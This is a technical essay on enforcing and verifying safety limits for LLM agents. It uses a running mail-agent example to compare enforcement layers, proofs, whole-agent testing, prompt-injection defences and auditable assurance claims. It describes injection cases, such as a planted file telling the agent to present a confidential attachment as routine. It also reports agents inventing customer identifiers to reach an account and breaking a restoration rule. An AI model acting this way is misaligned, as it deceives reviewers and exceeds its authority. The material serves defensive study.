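A check inside the harness has the most useful information, including the exact message, its approval and the source of each argument. But its boundary is weak, because other code in the same process may share the check's permissions. A check in the operating system or the network has a stronger boundary but usually has less information about what a request means.

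*AgentBouncer* (2026) blocks forbidden system calls before they take effect, so it can stop one action hidden inside a tool and let the tool's harmless actions continue. A language model decides whether to allow any request that a preset profile doesn't cover, and AgentBouncer reuses each decision for the rest of the run. Reusing decisions would not work for the mail limit, because the fourth request may look exactly like the first but need a different answer. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this danger in remembering earlier checks.

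*Kairos* (2026) places its monitor on the host machine, outside the agent's isolated environment, so its coverage doesn't depend on which actions the agent declares, as long as the isolation layer leaves no other channel open. Kairos can also hold an effect in a staging area and decide whether to allow it later, when more evidence is available. It must report any refusal to the agent, because otherwise the agent would continue as if the effect had gone through.

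Khan's remedy for the faulty pauses is SoundGate, a separate program that every effect must pass through before it happens. The operating system forces network traffic through it. SoundGate blocked every violation Khan had measured in the six frameworks and refused no legitimate change in a customer-service benchmark. The proofs cover a model of SoundGate. Khan compared the model with the deployed Rust code on 12 million operations and found no differences.

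| Where the check runs | Main strength | Reported cost | What must still hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the harness (Agenra) | It can use the message, its sources and its approval | Median of 1.27 to 3.04 milliseconds for a workflow of three to five calls | Every call goes through the check, and no other code in the process interferes |
| In a separate program, with network rules (SoundGate) | It covers network traffic whichever tool produces it | About 1 millisecond per change | No effect leaves through shared files, shared memory or other local channels |
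| In the operating system (Governed MCP) | The sandboxed agent can't alter the check | 11.3 microseconds for the rules and log; 0.33 to 0.56 seconds for the model's judgment, or 2.6 seconds on Anima OS itself | The operating system and sandbox are correct, and every path reaches the gateway |

These overheads come from different workloads, so small differences between them mean little. The clearest result is that a language model's judgment takes far more time than a fixed rule, wherever the check runs. A kernel that counts messages and matches approvals doesn't need a language model.

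*AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes enforcement at two levels. For each tool call, one layer computes a list of allowed system calls from the agent's identity, its permissions and the sources of its information. Linux then enforces the list on the tool and on every program the tool starts. Using both levels makes sense because a check on the request can't control what the tool does afterwards, and a check on system calls can't distinguish a legitimate file write from one prompted by a poisoned document.

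The drawback is the amount of software that users have to trust. AgentKernel's trusted computing base includes a remote registry of agents, the local agent kernel, three adapters, the Linux enforcement code, cryptography, and classifiers based on language models. Zou and colleagues describe this base as large and say they have not minimised it. They do not yet know how well the classifiers resist attack, and they have not machine-checked their invariants or thoroughly measured the system under realistic workloads.

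Zou and colleagues call the design non-bypassable, but this is true only if the three adapters are the agent's only routes to models, tools and storage. They leave it to whoever deploys the system to ensure this. AgentKernel is designed to meet one of Anderson's three requirements, that the system always invokes the mechanism, but it lacks much of the smallness that another requires so that people can analyse the mechanism completely.

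The mail team can combine the two levels with far less software. The kernel and dispatcher run as a separate process under their own account, and the dispatcher alone has the mail password. A network rule lets only the dispatcher connect to the mail server and limits the agent's process to its short list of services. The kernel can count messages without tracking every program on the machine, because the network rule blocks all programs except the dispatcher from the mail server.

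This arrangement still depends on the operating system, the adapter and that short list. If someone later adds a service that can send notifications to outsiders, U can rise above zero even if the kernel and its proof stay the same. The team should therefore repeat the inventory and the installation tests whenever the list changes.

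## Testing what the kernel's proof leaves out

Even if the mail team has done everything described so far, the agent can still do harm, or be useless, without violating any theorem. In that case, the kernel is correct, every external message passes through it, and the mail server delivers each authorised message at most once. The supplier then receives at most three messages per task, each approved by a person.

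### Failures that the kernel permits

The user again asks the agent to tell the supplier which bugs are still open. One project file is out of date, so the agent writes that bug 214 is fixed. The reviewer relies on the same file and approves the message. The kernel finds that q = 3 and A(m) = 1, and sends m. Its invariant still holds, because the equations only count messages and don't cover whether they are true.

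The reviewer can also approve something she would have refused if she had understood it. A stranger's file might tell the agent to attach a confidential plan and describe the message as a routine update. The reviewer has approved 40 such updates this week and doesn't open the attachment. Her approval is genuine, so P(m) goes up by 1 and the kernel allows the request.

Three messages that are harmless separately can together make a harmful disclosure. The first tells the supplier that a bug lets strangers into the billing service, the second that the fix will arrive on Friday, and the third which customers use the service. An outsider who has all three knows whom to attack and how long the opportunity will last. S is exactly 3 here, and a different person may have approved each message.

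A tool can report success when it has failed. For example, the mail server replies "accepted" and then loses the message. The harness writes "sent" into the history, and the agent tells the project leader that the supplier knows about the bugs. S is 1 and there are 0 deliveries, which is within the limit.

The policy may also leave out something the team needs. After its third message, the agent discovers that bug 214 is still open. The supplier needs a correction, but q is 0, so the kernel rejects the request even if the reviewer has approved it.

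The agent may also fail at its task. For example, it might search the wrong folder, run out of steps and send nothing. A trace with no sends satisfies S ≤ 3, and the transparency theorem doesn't rule out this failure because it covers only requests that the agent makes.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

The missing correction is an example of the requirement gap, which is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. The lost message falls under the model gap, the difference between the real world and what the developers assumed. Krentsel and colleagues give separate reasons why a team can't generally certify that either gap is closed.

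To certify that the requirement gap is closed, a team would have to show that its requirements permit exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept. Krentsel and colleagues consider two ways to do this. One is to record people's judgment of every possible behaviour, which would require a complete description of the world. People also recognise bad behaviour more easily than they can state a rule against it, and they revise their views when they see something new. For example, someone may not realise that large refunds need approval until an agent has paid its first four-figure refund. The other way is to have software predict people's judgments, but two predictors can match every past judgment and still give different answers for the next case.

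The model gap is hard to close because reasoning inside a model can't reveal what the model omits. The mail team could add lost messages to its model, but it still wouldn't know whether anything else was missing. Testing in the real world doesn't settle the question either, because some conditions, such as a large outage, are too rare or costly to test, and the world changes after the test.

Krentsel and colleagues allow an exception for bounded problems. An 8-bit adder has 65,536 possible input pairs. If people want only the correct sum for each pair, wrapping round at 256, a team can close both gaps for that property, though not for the adder's speed or power use. The mail kernel's own count is almost as narrow. "The supplier is correctly informed" is far broader, and the argument applies fully to it. But the argument concerns what a team can certify, and doesn't show that the gaps in a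 particular system are large.

They propose to keep narrowing the gaps after deployment, through what they call an assurance–revision loop. When someone rejects the system's behaviour, the team preserves the evidence and works out whether the fault lies in the program, the requirements, the model of the environment, the evaluation or a safeguard. It revises that part, repeats the verification and releases the new version gradually. For the missing correction, the mail team might allow one extra approved message to anyone who has received a wrong one. It would then prove that the new kernel enforces this limit and try it with one supplier first.

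This loop depends on someone noticing the failure, and a sent email can't be taken back. Krentsel and colleagues therefore combine the loop with narrow permissions, human approval of irreversible actions, and monitors that check the model's assumptions while the system runs. A monitor for the mail agent could compare the server's delivery reports with the agent's history and raise an alarm when a message goes missing. The paper doesn't measure how well the whole loop works, but most of the loop's parts are established practice in running large software services.

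### A valid proof of the wrong answer

The team might try to prevent false messages by making the agent prove what it writes. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, built a system that does this for questions about tables. A language model translates the question into a formal goal in Lean. Ordinary software looks up values in the table and gives them to Lean as facts, and the model must derive the answer from those facts. The model can't add its own facts, so every verified answer rests on a recorded lookup and a valid derivation.

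The system answered all 120 test questions correctly when given formal goals prepared in advance. When the model wrote the goals itself, it sometimes mistranslated the question, and Lean accepted the resulting wrong answer in 3.3% of cases with Claude Sonnet and 1.7% with Claude Opus.

One question asked for the average market value of the top five companies in the oil and gas industry. The model left "top five" out of the formal goal, so the system averaged all the oil and gas companies in the table. The lookup was real and the derivation was valid for that goal, but the answer was 241.6 billion instead of the correct 276.06 billion.

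In another case, the model's notes recorded that it had restricted a question to mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the formal goal contained no such restriction. Ren points out that software could catch this mismatch by comparing the notes with the goal. That comparison would have missed the "top five" error, because the notes and the goal contained the same wrong choice.

The mail agent could make a similar mistake if the supplier asked about critical bugs and the agent proved a statement about all bugs. The team can audit the kernel's few theorems once, but the model writes a new formal statement for every question, so people can't realistically check them all. The source can also be wrong. An answer derived correctly from an out-of-date file would still wrongly say that bug 214 is fixed.

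### Testing the whole agent

To find these failures, the team has to run the model, harness, kernel and tools together and examine what happened. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, is a useful example. Each run starts in a fresh, isolated environment with its own files and services. A detector examines the final state and the event records to determine separately whether the agent caused the specified harm and whether it completed the task. A run counts as harmful even if the agent later repairs the harm. If the detector can't collect the evidence, the result is marked unresolved rather than safe.

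The mail team could create one problem at a time:

| Test condition | What to examine afterwards |
|---|---|
| A project file disagrees with the current bug list | The bugs named in the message the supplier received |
| A file tells the agent to describe a confidential attachment as routine | Whether a reviewer who doesn't know about the planted file approves the message |
| Three requests have answers that are sensitive only in combination | All three delivered messages, read together |
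| The mail server accepts a message and then loses it | The supplier's inbox and what the agent tells the project leader |
| The agent learns of a mistake after its third message | Whether the supplier gets a correction by some permitted route |
| Nothing is wrong | Whether the supplier gets the right answer |

The result can be no more reliable than the check at the end of each run. *Veritas* (2026) examined the automatic checkers for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. It used the correct actions for each task to generate near misses, which are runs that are almost correct but get something wrong. On 33 tasks, the checker accepted at least one near miss, even though it rejected an agent that did nothing. On those tasks, it caught only 53% of the near misses on average. A mail test that checks only whether the supplier received a message would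 have the same weakness.

A good overall score also doesn't show that each part is working. In *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, Alzahrani (2026) studied a simulated investment agent with no language model and found that bypassing the component that checked its market forecasts had no visible effect on its results. The mail agent could score just as well with its kernel turned off if no test task led it to try to send a fourth message or an unapproved one.

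Alzahrani also replaced components one at a time with perfect versions. If the results improve, the original component was causing some of the loss. If they don't, the component may still be faulty, because a later component may not use its output. For example, the mail agent's messages might still be wrong when the team gives it a perfect list of bugs. The agent's own search could still be bad, but the test wouldn't show it if the model doesn't use the list.

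### What 1,000 clean tests show

Suppose the team runs 1,000 tests and finds no failures. Assume that the tests are independent and representative of real tasks, and that the agent fails in a fraction p of tasks. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003
```

The team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no more than about 0.3%. At 10,000 tasks a day, that could mean up to about 30 failures a day. The true rate could be much lower, but the team can't establish that with 1,000 tests. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so the team would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to bring it down to one failure a day.

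A lenient checker weakens the bound. If it detects only 53% of failures, 1,000 clean results are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.56%, or 56 failures a day.

Serious failures can be rarer than this. Krentsel and colleagues report that the breaches Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 occurred in three of 141,006 evaluation runs. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three. The breaches also depended on a misconfigured environment, so a sample from correctly configured environments would have missed them.

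#### Attackers and new models

An adaptive attacker breaks the assumption that the tests are representative. Suppose one file in 100,000 contains wording that makes the mail agent deceive its reviewer. A test with 1,000 random files has about a 1% chance of including one. An attacker who discovers the wording can put it in every file they send, and the agent may fail almost every time it reads one. The earlier bound applies only to ordinary files, so it doesn't limit the failure rate under attack.

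Test results also become unreliable when the agent's model changes. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, chat, banking and travel tasks while reading text that may contain an attacker's instructions. In one defence, Progent, the agent's own model writes the rules that limit its tool calls. Among Qwen3 models using Progent, attacks succeeded in 3.0% of runs with the smallest model and 14.2% with the largest. A team that tested the smallest model and then installed the largest would have badly underestimated the risk.

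The kernel's theorem still holds if the team changes the model, but the team has to repeat its whole-agent tests because the new model may write worse messages or describe its messages more persuasively.

#### Guarantees with probabilities

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a middle course between proof and testing, using assume-guarantee contracts that hold with a stated probability. One layer checks the agent's plan against instructions and policy, another checks that the surroundings are suitable, and the last controls physical movement. If the layers fail with probabilities f₁, f₂ and f₃, the chance that at least one fails is no more than f₁ + f₂ + f₃, even if their failures are related. If each probability is 0.1%, the bound is 0.3%, which again allows 30 failures in 10,000 tasks.

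The addition is sound, but it requires estimates of the three probabilities. Bensalem and colleagues list as open problems how to estimate them from runs that aren't independent and how to keep the estimates valid as conditions change. Their framework therefore combines statistical evidence without solving these problems, which are the main weakness of such evidence.

Other systems use probabilities to give warnings. ProbGuard, for example, learns from past runs how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour in household tasks by 65.37% while the agent completed 80.4% of the tasks. About a third of the unsafe behaviour remained, so such a system could supplement the mail kernel but not enforce its limit.

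### What enforcement costs

Blocking an agent's actions can stop it from doing its job. Xu and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo with 15 openly available models, most of them small. All the defences in the table use ordinary code to enforce a restriction, but they differ in where the restriction comes from.

| Defence | What the code enforces | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks in 13,935 attempts |
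|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 59.4% | 2,322 |
| Progent | Rules for tool calls, written by the model | 43.8% | 676 |
| IPIGuard | A plan of tool calls, written by the model before it reads any results | 40.1% | 435 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist of arguments, both written by the model | 35.7% | 214 |
| CapLite | Changes planned in advance, with recipients, amounts and other targets stated in the user's request | 28.1% | 0 |
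| CaMeL | A program written by the model, with rules about where each value came from | 24.9% | 20 |

CapLite stopped every attack but cut the share of completed tasks by about half. Xu and colleagues, who designed it, attribute most of the loss to the small models' poor planning. In 43% of CapLite's failures without an attack, the plan left out a change that the task needed. But the design also makes planning harder, because the model must commit to its changes before reading anything. In other failures, CapLite required the user to confirm a value, but the benchmark had no way to reply. A real user might have answered, so the test probably overstates that part of the loss.

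The drop in task completion varies greatly with the model and the rules. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) cites an earlier result in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 29.97%. Xu and colleagues found that one small model failed to produce a working CaMeL program in 68% of its runs, so the drop can be severe with a weak model.

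*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared two policies in the same enforcement system. Agents completed 62.5% of tasks under a policy based on where data came from and 33.2% under one that tracked labels for trust and secrecy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a design with near-perfect security and no loss of task success, which suggests that enforcement doesn't have to reduce task success by much.

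None of these studies measures a kernel as narrow as the mail team's. That kernel's rules affect only external messages, so they should block less useful work than a policy that tracks all of the agent's data. When Shivakumar and colleagues tested their guard under attack, it did not change the number of tasks completed.

#### The "verifier tax"

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker that is itself a language model. The study used two fairly small models and airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, another customer-service benchmark. The checker could reject an action and ask the agent to revise it. In 2,970 runs across three designs, the researchers counted completed tasks and "safe successes", which are tasks completed without breaking a rule.

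| Model and tasks | Completed without the checker | Completed with it | Safe successes without it | Safe successes with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The checker's clearest drawback was extra computation, since the agents with it processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text. Task completion hardly changed. Dantas and colleagues cite this study as evidence that agents respond to blocking by finding other unsafe routes, but safe successes were just as rare without the checker. They give the evidence their lowest rating for certainty because it comes from a single study of a narrow set of tasks.

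Many of the violations involved invented identifiers. In one run without the checker, a customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test system accepted the made-up details and gave the agent access to an account. Sah and colleagues suggest requiring every identifier to come from an earlier lookup. A kernel can enforce this rule exactly, as Agenra does when it requires an argument to come from a particular tool.

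### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Researchers who advocate "guaranteed safe AI" want proofs to cover much more than a message quota. Their approach needs a model of how an AI's actions affect the world, a formal specification of the harms the AI must avoid, and a verifier to check a proof that the AI avoids those harms in the model. Proof-Carrying Contracts has a similar structure on a small scale. Moon and Varshney make the narrower claim that, for containment, a proof can guarantee what crosses the agent's boundary without assuming anything about the language model.

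The best argument for both positions is that test results may not hold for attackers or new models, whereas a guarantee that holds for every action already covers them. CapLite supports this argument, although its guarantee comes from its design and not from a machine-checked proof. No attack succeeded on any of the 15 models, and an audit of 25,452 runs found no violation of CapLite's two rules.

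Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model or a complete specification of harm. Krentsel and colleagues warn that a proof based on the wrong requirements or the wrong model "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively." Containment avoids much of this problem by covering less. CapLite, for example, restricts who receives a message but not what the message says, so it would not block a false list of bugs. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently designed defences failed to solve mostly the same few cases, including a payment directed by a document, and suggests that these cases mark a limit of any defence based on tracking information. Bensalem and colleagues add that no single checkpoint can certify an agent as safe, because some necessary facts become available only later in the run.

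Proponents can reply that a world model only has to include everything that could happen, without being accurate in every detail, and that its builders can assume the worst about whatever they don't know. The mail kernel already treats the language model this way, and the team could do the same for the mail server by assuming that it may lose any message. Similarly, a specification can forbid a short list of serious effects without defining harm in general, and leave the rest to other safeguards.

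The critics' best answer is that "everything that could happen" is itself a claim about the world, which no proof inside the model can establish. Worst-case assumptions can also stop the agent from acting. If the supplier might misuse any information it receives, no message is provably harmless, so the agent can't send anything. The losses on AgentDojo come from much milder restrictions.

The proponents have the better case on the limit of three approved messages, because the team can state that property exactly and make only modest assumptions about the world. The critics are more convincing on a claim such as "no message will harm the supplier", since none of the designs discussed here specifies that harm and a worst-case model of the supplier would stop the agent from working. To change that assessment, proponents would need to show an agent that remains useful under a proved limit on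 some broader harm, and report how often events outside its world model occurred during months of real use.

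## Stating what the evidence supports and keeping the statement current

Suppose a customer asks whether the mail agent is safe, and a salesperson answers, "Our agent is provably safe." The team has evidence, including a theorem, installation tests and tests of the whole agent, but the answer doesn't identify the agent's version, the harm it avoids or the proven statement. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives "our agent is safe" as an example of a claim that fails before anyone reads a record.

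### A form for an assurance claim

An assurance claim should let a reader who doesn't know the system work out what would make the claim false and when it stops applying. The form below has eight fields for this. The entries, including the version numbers, are examples for the mail agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject and version | Mail agent release 12, with kernel snapshot 4 |
| Property | In each task, people outside the team receive at most three messages from the agent, and a reviewer approved the exact text and address of each one |
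| Scope | All tasks on the team's production server since 1 October 2026 |
| Assumptions | Only the dispatcher can send messages outside the team; the mail server delivers each authorised message at most once; only a logged-in reviewer can create an approval; the compiler, runtime, operating system and hardware work correctly |
| Evidence type | Proved for the kernel's rule; tested for the dispatcher and the reviewer's login; assumed for the mail server, compiler, runtime, operating system and hardware |
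| Checker | Lean 4.34.0 and an independent proof checker for the theorems; a colleague who didn't build the gate for the tests |
| Exclusions | Whether messages are true, whether they reveal too much together, whether the reviewer understood them, and whether useful messages arrive |
| Events that require review | A change to the tools, permissions, policy, kernel, compiler or mail company; a soundness fix in Lean; any delivery without a matching kernel decision |

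The evidence field needs a small, fixed vocabulary, because people use "verified" for anything from a theorem to a quick look.

| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | A proof checker accepted a theorem, and the team audited what it says | The kernel's rule allows at most three sends |
| Tested | The team tried cases it had chosen and recorded the results | The agent's account couldn't reach the mail server directly |
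| Observed | The team saw it in real use, without choosing the cases | Every delivery in September matched a kernel decision |
| Assumed | The claim depends on it, and a named person agreed to rely on it | The mail server delivers each authorised message at most once |
| Unknown | Nobody has checked, or the record is missing | Whether the reviewer opened the attachment |

Each label applies to one statement. The limit on deliveries depends on a proved statement and several assumed ones, so the team can't label the limit itself proved. It can say that the limit follows from the theorem if the assumptions hold, which is the form each guarantee takes in Agenra's list of conditions.

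The subject field matters because evidence about one system may not apply to a very similar one. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 recorded runs of a telephone company's customer-service agent. One rule forbade restoring a phone line after a record had shown that its contract had ended. The rule applied in 32 runs, and the agent broke it in 30. When Huang replayed the recorded tool calls through a gate, the gate rejected every forbidden restoration. The claim "The agent never restores such a line" is false for the original agent but an exact guarantee for an agent with the gate, as long as every tool call passes through the gate and the gate keeps the contract record. Huang didn't run the agent after a refusal, so the replay doesn't show what the gated agent would do next.

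### Four claims in place of "provably safe"

The salesperson's sentence combines four subjects that need different evidence. The first is a mathematical model of the kernel, which for the mail agent is its transition rule.

| Subject | A claim the team could make | Evidence it needs | Wording that would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the kernel | For every finite sequence of requests and approvals, the rule allows at most three sends and never sends a message more often than it received approvals for it | A proof that a current proof checker accepts, a list of its axioms, and an audit of the statement | "Our agent can't send a fourth message" |
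| Running kernel | The kernel program in release 12 follows this rule if the compiler, runtime, operating system and hardware work correctly | A record that the program came from the proved source, tests on extreme inputs, and a check that the server runs this program | "Our kernel is guaranteed to be free of bugs" |
| Installed gate | Outsiders receive at most three messages per task from release 12, each with a reviewer's approval, under the listed assumptions | All of the above, an inventory of routes and passwords, tests of delivery and refusal, and a comparison with the mail server's log | "We verify every action our agent takes" |
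| Whole agent | In 1,000 test tasks that represent our customers' requests, we found no message with a wrong list of bugs or confidential material | Tests with the installed language model, a description of how the team chose the tasks, and a check of the software that scored them | "Our agent is provably safe" |

"Our agent can't send a fourth message" is false if the agent has a shell that can send mail, even though the rule's theorem is true. "Free of bugs" is an overstatement because only two properties were proved. "Every action" is wrong because the gate covers only external messages. Even a claim to cover every path of one kind can fail. Governed MCP made such a claim and later withdrew it.

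The whole-agent claim has the weakest evidence, though it is closest to what the customer asked. The 1,000 clean tests support only a statistical upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate in similar tasks. It helps to check the grammatical subject of any sentence that contains "proved". The mail team can say that the kernel's rule was proved, but not that the agent was.

### Claims that an outsider can check

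A precise claim is still hard to check if nobody outside the team can obtain the evidence. Zhao calls a claim auditable if four things are fixed before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. Zhao adapted these conditions from professional assurance work, where practitioners, before accepting a job, ask whether suitable criteria and evidence exist.

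An auditor can reach three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show a violation. It is *supported* if the records show that they captured every action in scope and that each one met the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record.

In Zhao's example, which is close to the mail agent, a firm states that "a person approves every external email." The auditable version covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. For each one, an authorization server must already have held a permission from a signed-in person that named the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. Passing this audit would not establish the firm's original claim, because the audit leaves out emails without attachments and lets one permission cover a batch of documents for the same recipient.

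The example follows several emails:

- For one, the logs of the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway all agree, so the email met the policy.
- For another, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server's complete log contains no permission. This one email contradicts the claim for the whole month.
- For a third, the server lost its log for the relevant hour. The permission may have existed, so the verdict on this email is undecidable.
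- The agent's signed log contains three emails where the gateway's log contains four. Several people may have used the account, so the auditor can't tell who sent the extra one.

Zhao proves that an agent's own log can never be enough for a verdict of "supported". In one possible history of the month, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" would be wrong in the second. Signatures don't help, because the incomplete log has valid signatures too. Zhao cites an experiment in which a tamper-evident chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, whereas a log outside the harness flagged all 28.

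The proof assumes that the independent record is accurate and that the audited party can't alter it. Zhao wrote the example for teaching and hasn't tested the method on real audits. The argument is still a good reason to reject the claim "our signed logs prove that we approved everything".

A customer of the mail team is auditing the whole team, so the kernel's log can't support the claim by itself. The mail company's log is more independent, but it doesn't record where one task ends and the next begins. If the team supplies those boundaries, it could hide a fourth message by splitting one task into two. The customer could instead keep a list of the tasks it requested.

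The number of expected records must also come from an independent source. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, suggests calculating coverage by dividing the number of expected events that have a valid record by the total number expected. If the mail server delivered 200 messages and the kernel's log accounts for 198, coverage is 99%. If the team took the expected number from the kernel's log instead, it would calculate 100% and miss the two unrecorded messages. Brömme warns that even 100% coverage doesn't prove a log complete, because the list of expected events may have gaps.

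Records can show what the agent did in March, but not that it will never send a fourth message in April. To establish that, the customer needs both the theorem and evidence that the gate remains in place.

### Two sets of published claims

Nucleus is a security kernel for AI agents, written in Rust. Its *Verified Claims* lists nine claims, each with a plain-English version, the evidence, a statement of what it does not prove, and an automatic check that blocks a code change if the evidence stops passing. This format is better than simply claiming that the kernel is verified, but some of the evidence is weaker than the headings suggest.

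Lean theorems support the claim that combining data never makes it less restricted. They cover how labels combine, and the developers say the theorems don't show that the original labels are right. For the claim that secret data can't reach a less secret destination, the "Proved in" entry lists only 21 unit tests and a test that some forbidden code fails to compile. The compiler's rule is strong where it applies, but only tests, not proofs, cover the data flow at run time.

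Another claim is that no one can cause a side effect through Nucleus' main interface without first passing a check of the action's obligations. This is false as written, because the list of known gaps further down describes a method of that interface that skips the check. The claim would be accurate if it covered only the methods that developers are supposed to use. The list also gives 146 places in two other components that call the operating system or the network directly. Those calls still get a permission check, but they bypass the layer meant to control effects, so a bug there could cause an effect without any check. The developers deserve credit for publishing the gaps, but someone who reads only the claims will overestimate what Nucleus guarantees.

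The most useful of the nine includes a negative result. Nucleus turns code repository and branch names into identifiers, replacing characters that the identifiers can't contain. The developers proved which characters it keeps and showed that different names can produce the same identifier. For example, "a/b" and "a-b" both become "a-b". The developers therefore warn against using the identifier alone to decide who has access.

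L3M, a harness from Amazon written in Lean, comes with a list of what each main guarantee rests on (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026). A tool grades each guarantee by examining its proof, so whoever writes a theorem can't simply declare a better grade. The grades distinguish proofs that need only Lean's proof checker from those that rely on compiled evaluation or on a named assumption. For example, the theorem that the harness can undo a file edit has an explicit premise that Git, which stores the old version, returns the bytes it was given.

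The grade covers only what appears in the proof. L3M gives each tool a token for the access it may use, and the guarantee depends on these tokens being impossible to forge. The build process enforces this, but no theorem proves it. The researchers say so beside the guarantee, where readers are likely to notice.

A theorem with a good grade can also be narrower than its heading. In one heading, Eisenach and colleagues state that an agent and all its descendants can never spend more than the first agent's budget, but the theorem covers only a single round of loans. If a parent with 100 model calls lends 60 to one child and 30 to another, the two loans and the 10 calls it keeps add up to no more than 100. They acknowledge that later loans and repayments need a further proof. They also publish a counterexample to a simpler version of their theorem about permissions, in which a child's permissions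 exceed those stored for the first agent because the child also gets access to its parent's own branches. The theorem they proved allows for this.

According to the L3M paper, no theorem covers a whole session, and the combination of the individual checks is argued for but not proved. L3M therefore supports precise claims about many checks in the code that runs, but not the claim that an agent is safe.

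Its "proof checker alone" grade also needs a Lean version number. The published description refers to a build with Lean 4.32.0, which predates the soundness fixes of July and August 2026. Nothing suggests that any L3M theorem is false, but someone should recheck the proofs with a repaired version before relying on the grade.

### Assurance cases and missing assumptions

The mail team's claim depends on several kinds of evidence, and an assurance case shows how they fit together. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an assurance case as consisting of claims, evidence and an argument. Evidence supports the lowest claims, and each step of the argument uses lower claims to establish a higher one, up to a single top claim.

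Part of the mail agent's case could look like this:

```
Top claim: outsiders receive at most three messages per task (D ≤ 3)

  1. The kernel authorises at most three (S ≤ 3)
       Evidence: theorem, statement audit, build record
  2. No external message leaves by another route (U = 0)
       Evidence: inventory of routes and passwords, installation tests
  3. The server delivers each authorised message at most once
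       Evidence: the mail company's commitment, tests with lost replies

Argument: claim 3 gives D ≤ S + U, and claims 1 and 2 give S + U ≤ 3
```

Suppose the team connects the agent to a new online service without checking whether that service can send notifications to outsiders. Claim 2 no longer has adequate evidence, so the top claim loses its support, although it may still be true. The team can say only that if nothing leaves by another route, outsiders receive at most three messages. More evidence for claim 1, such as a third proof checker, would not help. It would also be misleading to say that the team has established two of the three claims, because those two alone do not limit D.

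The same thing happens when the team adds up limits on the risk of separate failures, as in the three-layer architecture that Bensalem and colleagues propose. Without evidence about messages that bypass the gate, the team can give no limit below 100% for them, so the total limit is also 100%. Huang notes that the uncertainty in the limits also adds up. If two limits each hold with 95% confidence, their total holds with at least 90% confidence.

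Bloomfield and Rushby say that identifying assumptions about the environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part of the engineering process. They also want three checks on the software itself: that the specification matches the requirements, that the program matches the specification, and that any code that doesn't come from the requirements does no unacceptable harm. The mail kernel's theorem helps with the second check but not the third.

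Good prior evidence also makes tests more informative. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance of another *n* hours without failure at about 50%. If there was already good reason for 95% confidence that the system had no faults, another 10*n* hours without failure is likely. This result holds only if conditions stay the same, so it is of little use after someone replaces the agent's language model. Bloomfield and Rushby also consider such strong prior confidence infeasible for AI components at present, and recommend guarding those components with simpler, well-understood ones. The mail kernel is a guard of this kind.

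Bloomfield and Rushby want people to challenge the case actively, because a neat diagram can hide a bad argument. For the mail agent, the most useful challenge is to look for a fourth route out of the system, since finding one would immediately defeat the top claim.

### What attestation adds

The customer may accept the theorem but doubt that the team's server runs the proved program. Remote attestation can help. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents with a guardrail, which is software that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls.

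1. The developer loads the public guardrail code into a protected area of a computer. The hardware or cloud platform computes a fingerprint of that code.
2. The developer then loads the private agent. The guardrail code handles everything that goes into or out of it.
3. When the agent answers, the platform signs a statement that contains the code's fingerprint and a fingerprint of the request and the answer.
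4. The user checks the signature, computes the expected fingerprint from the public code, and compares the two.

Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed statement in 100 and the answer in another 100. The user's check detected every change. Responses and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, which would matter little for a mail agent that has to wait for a reviewer.

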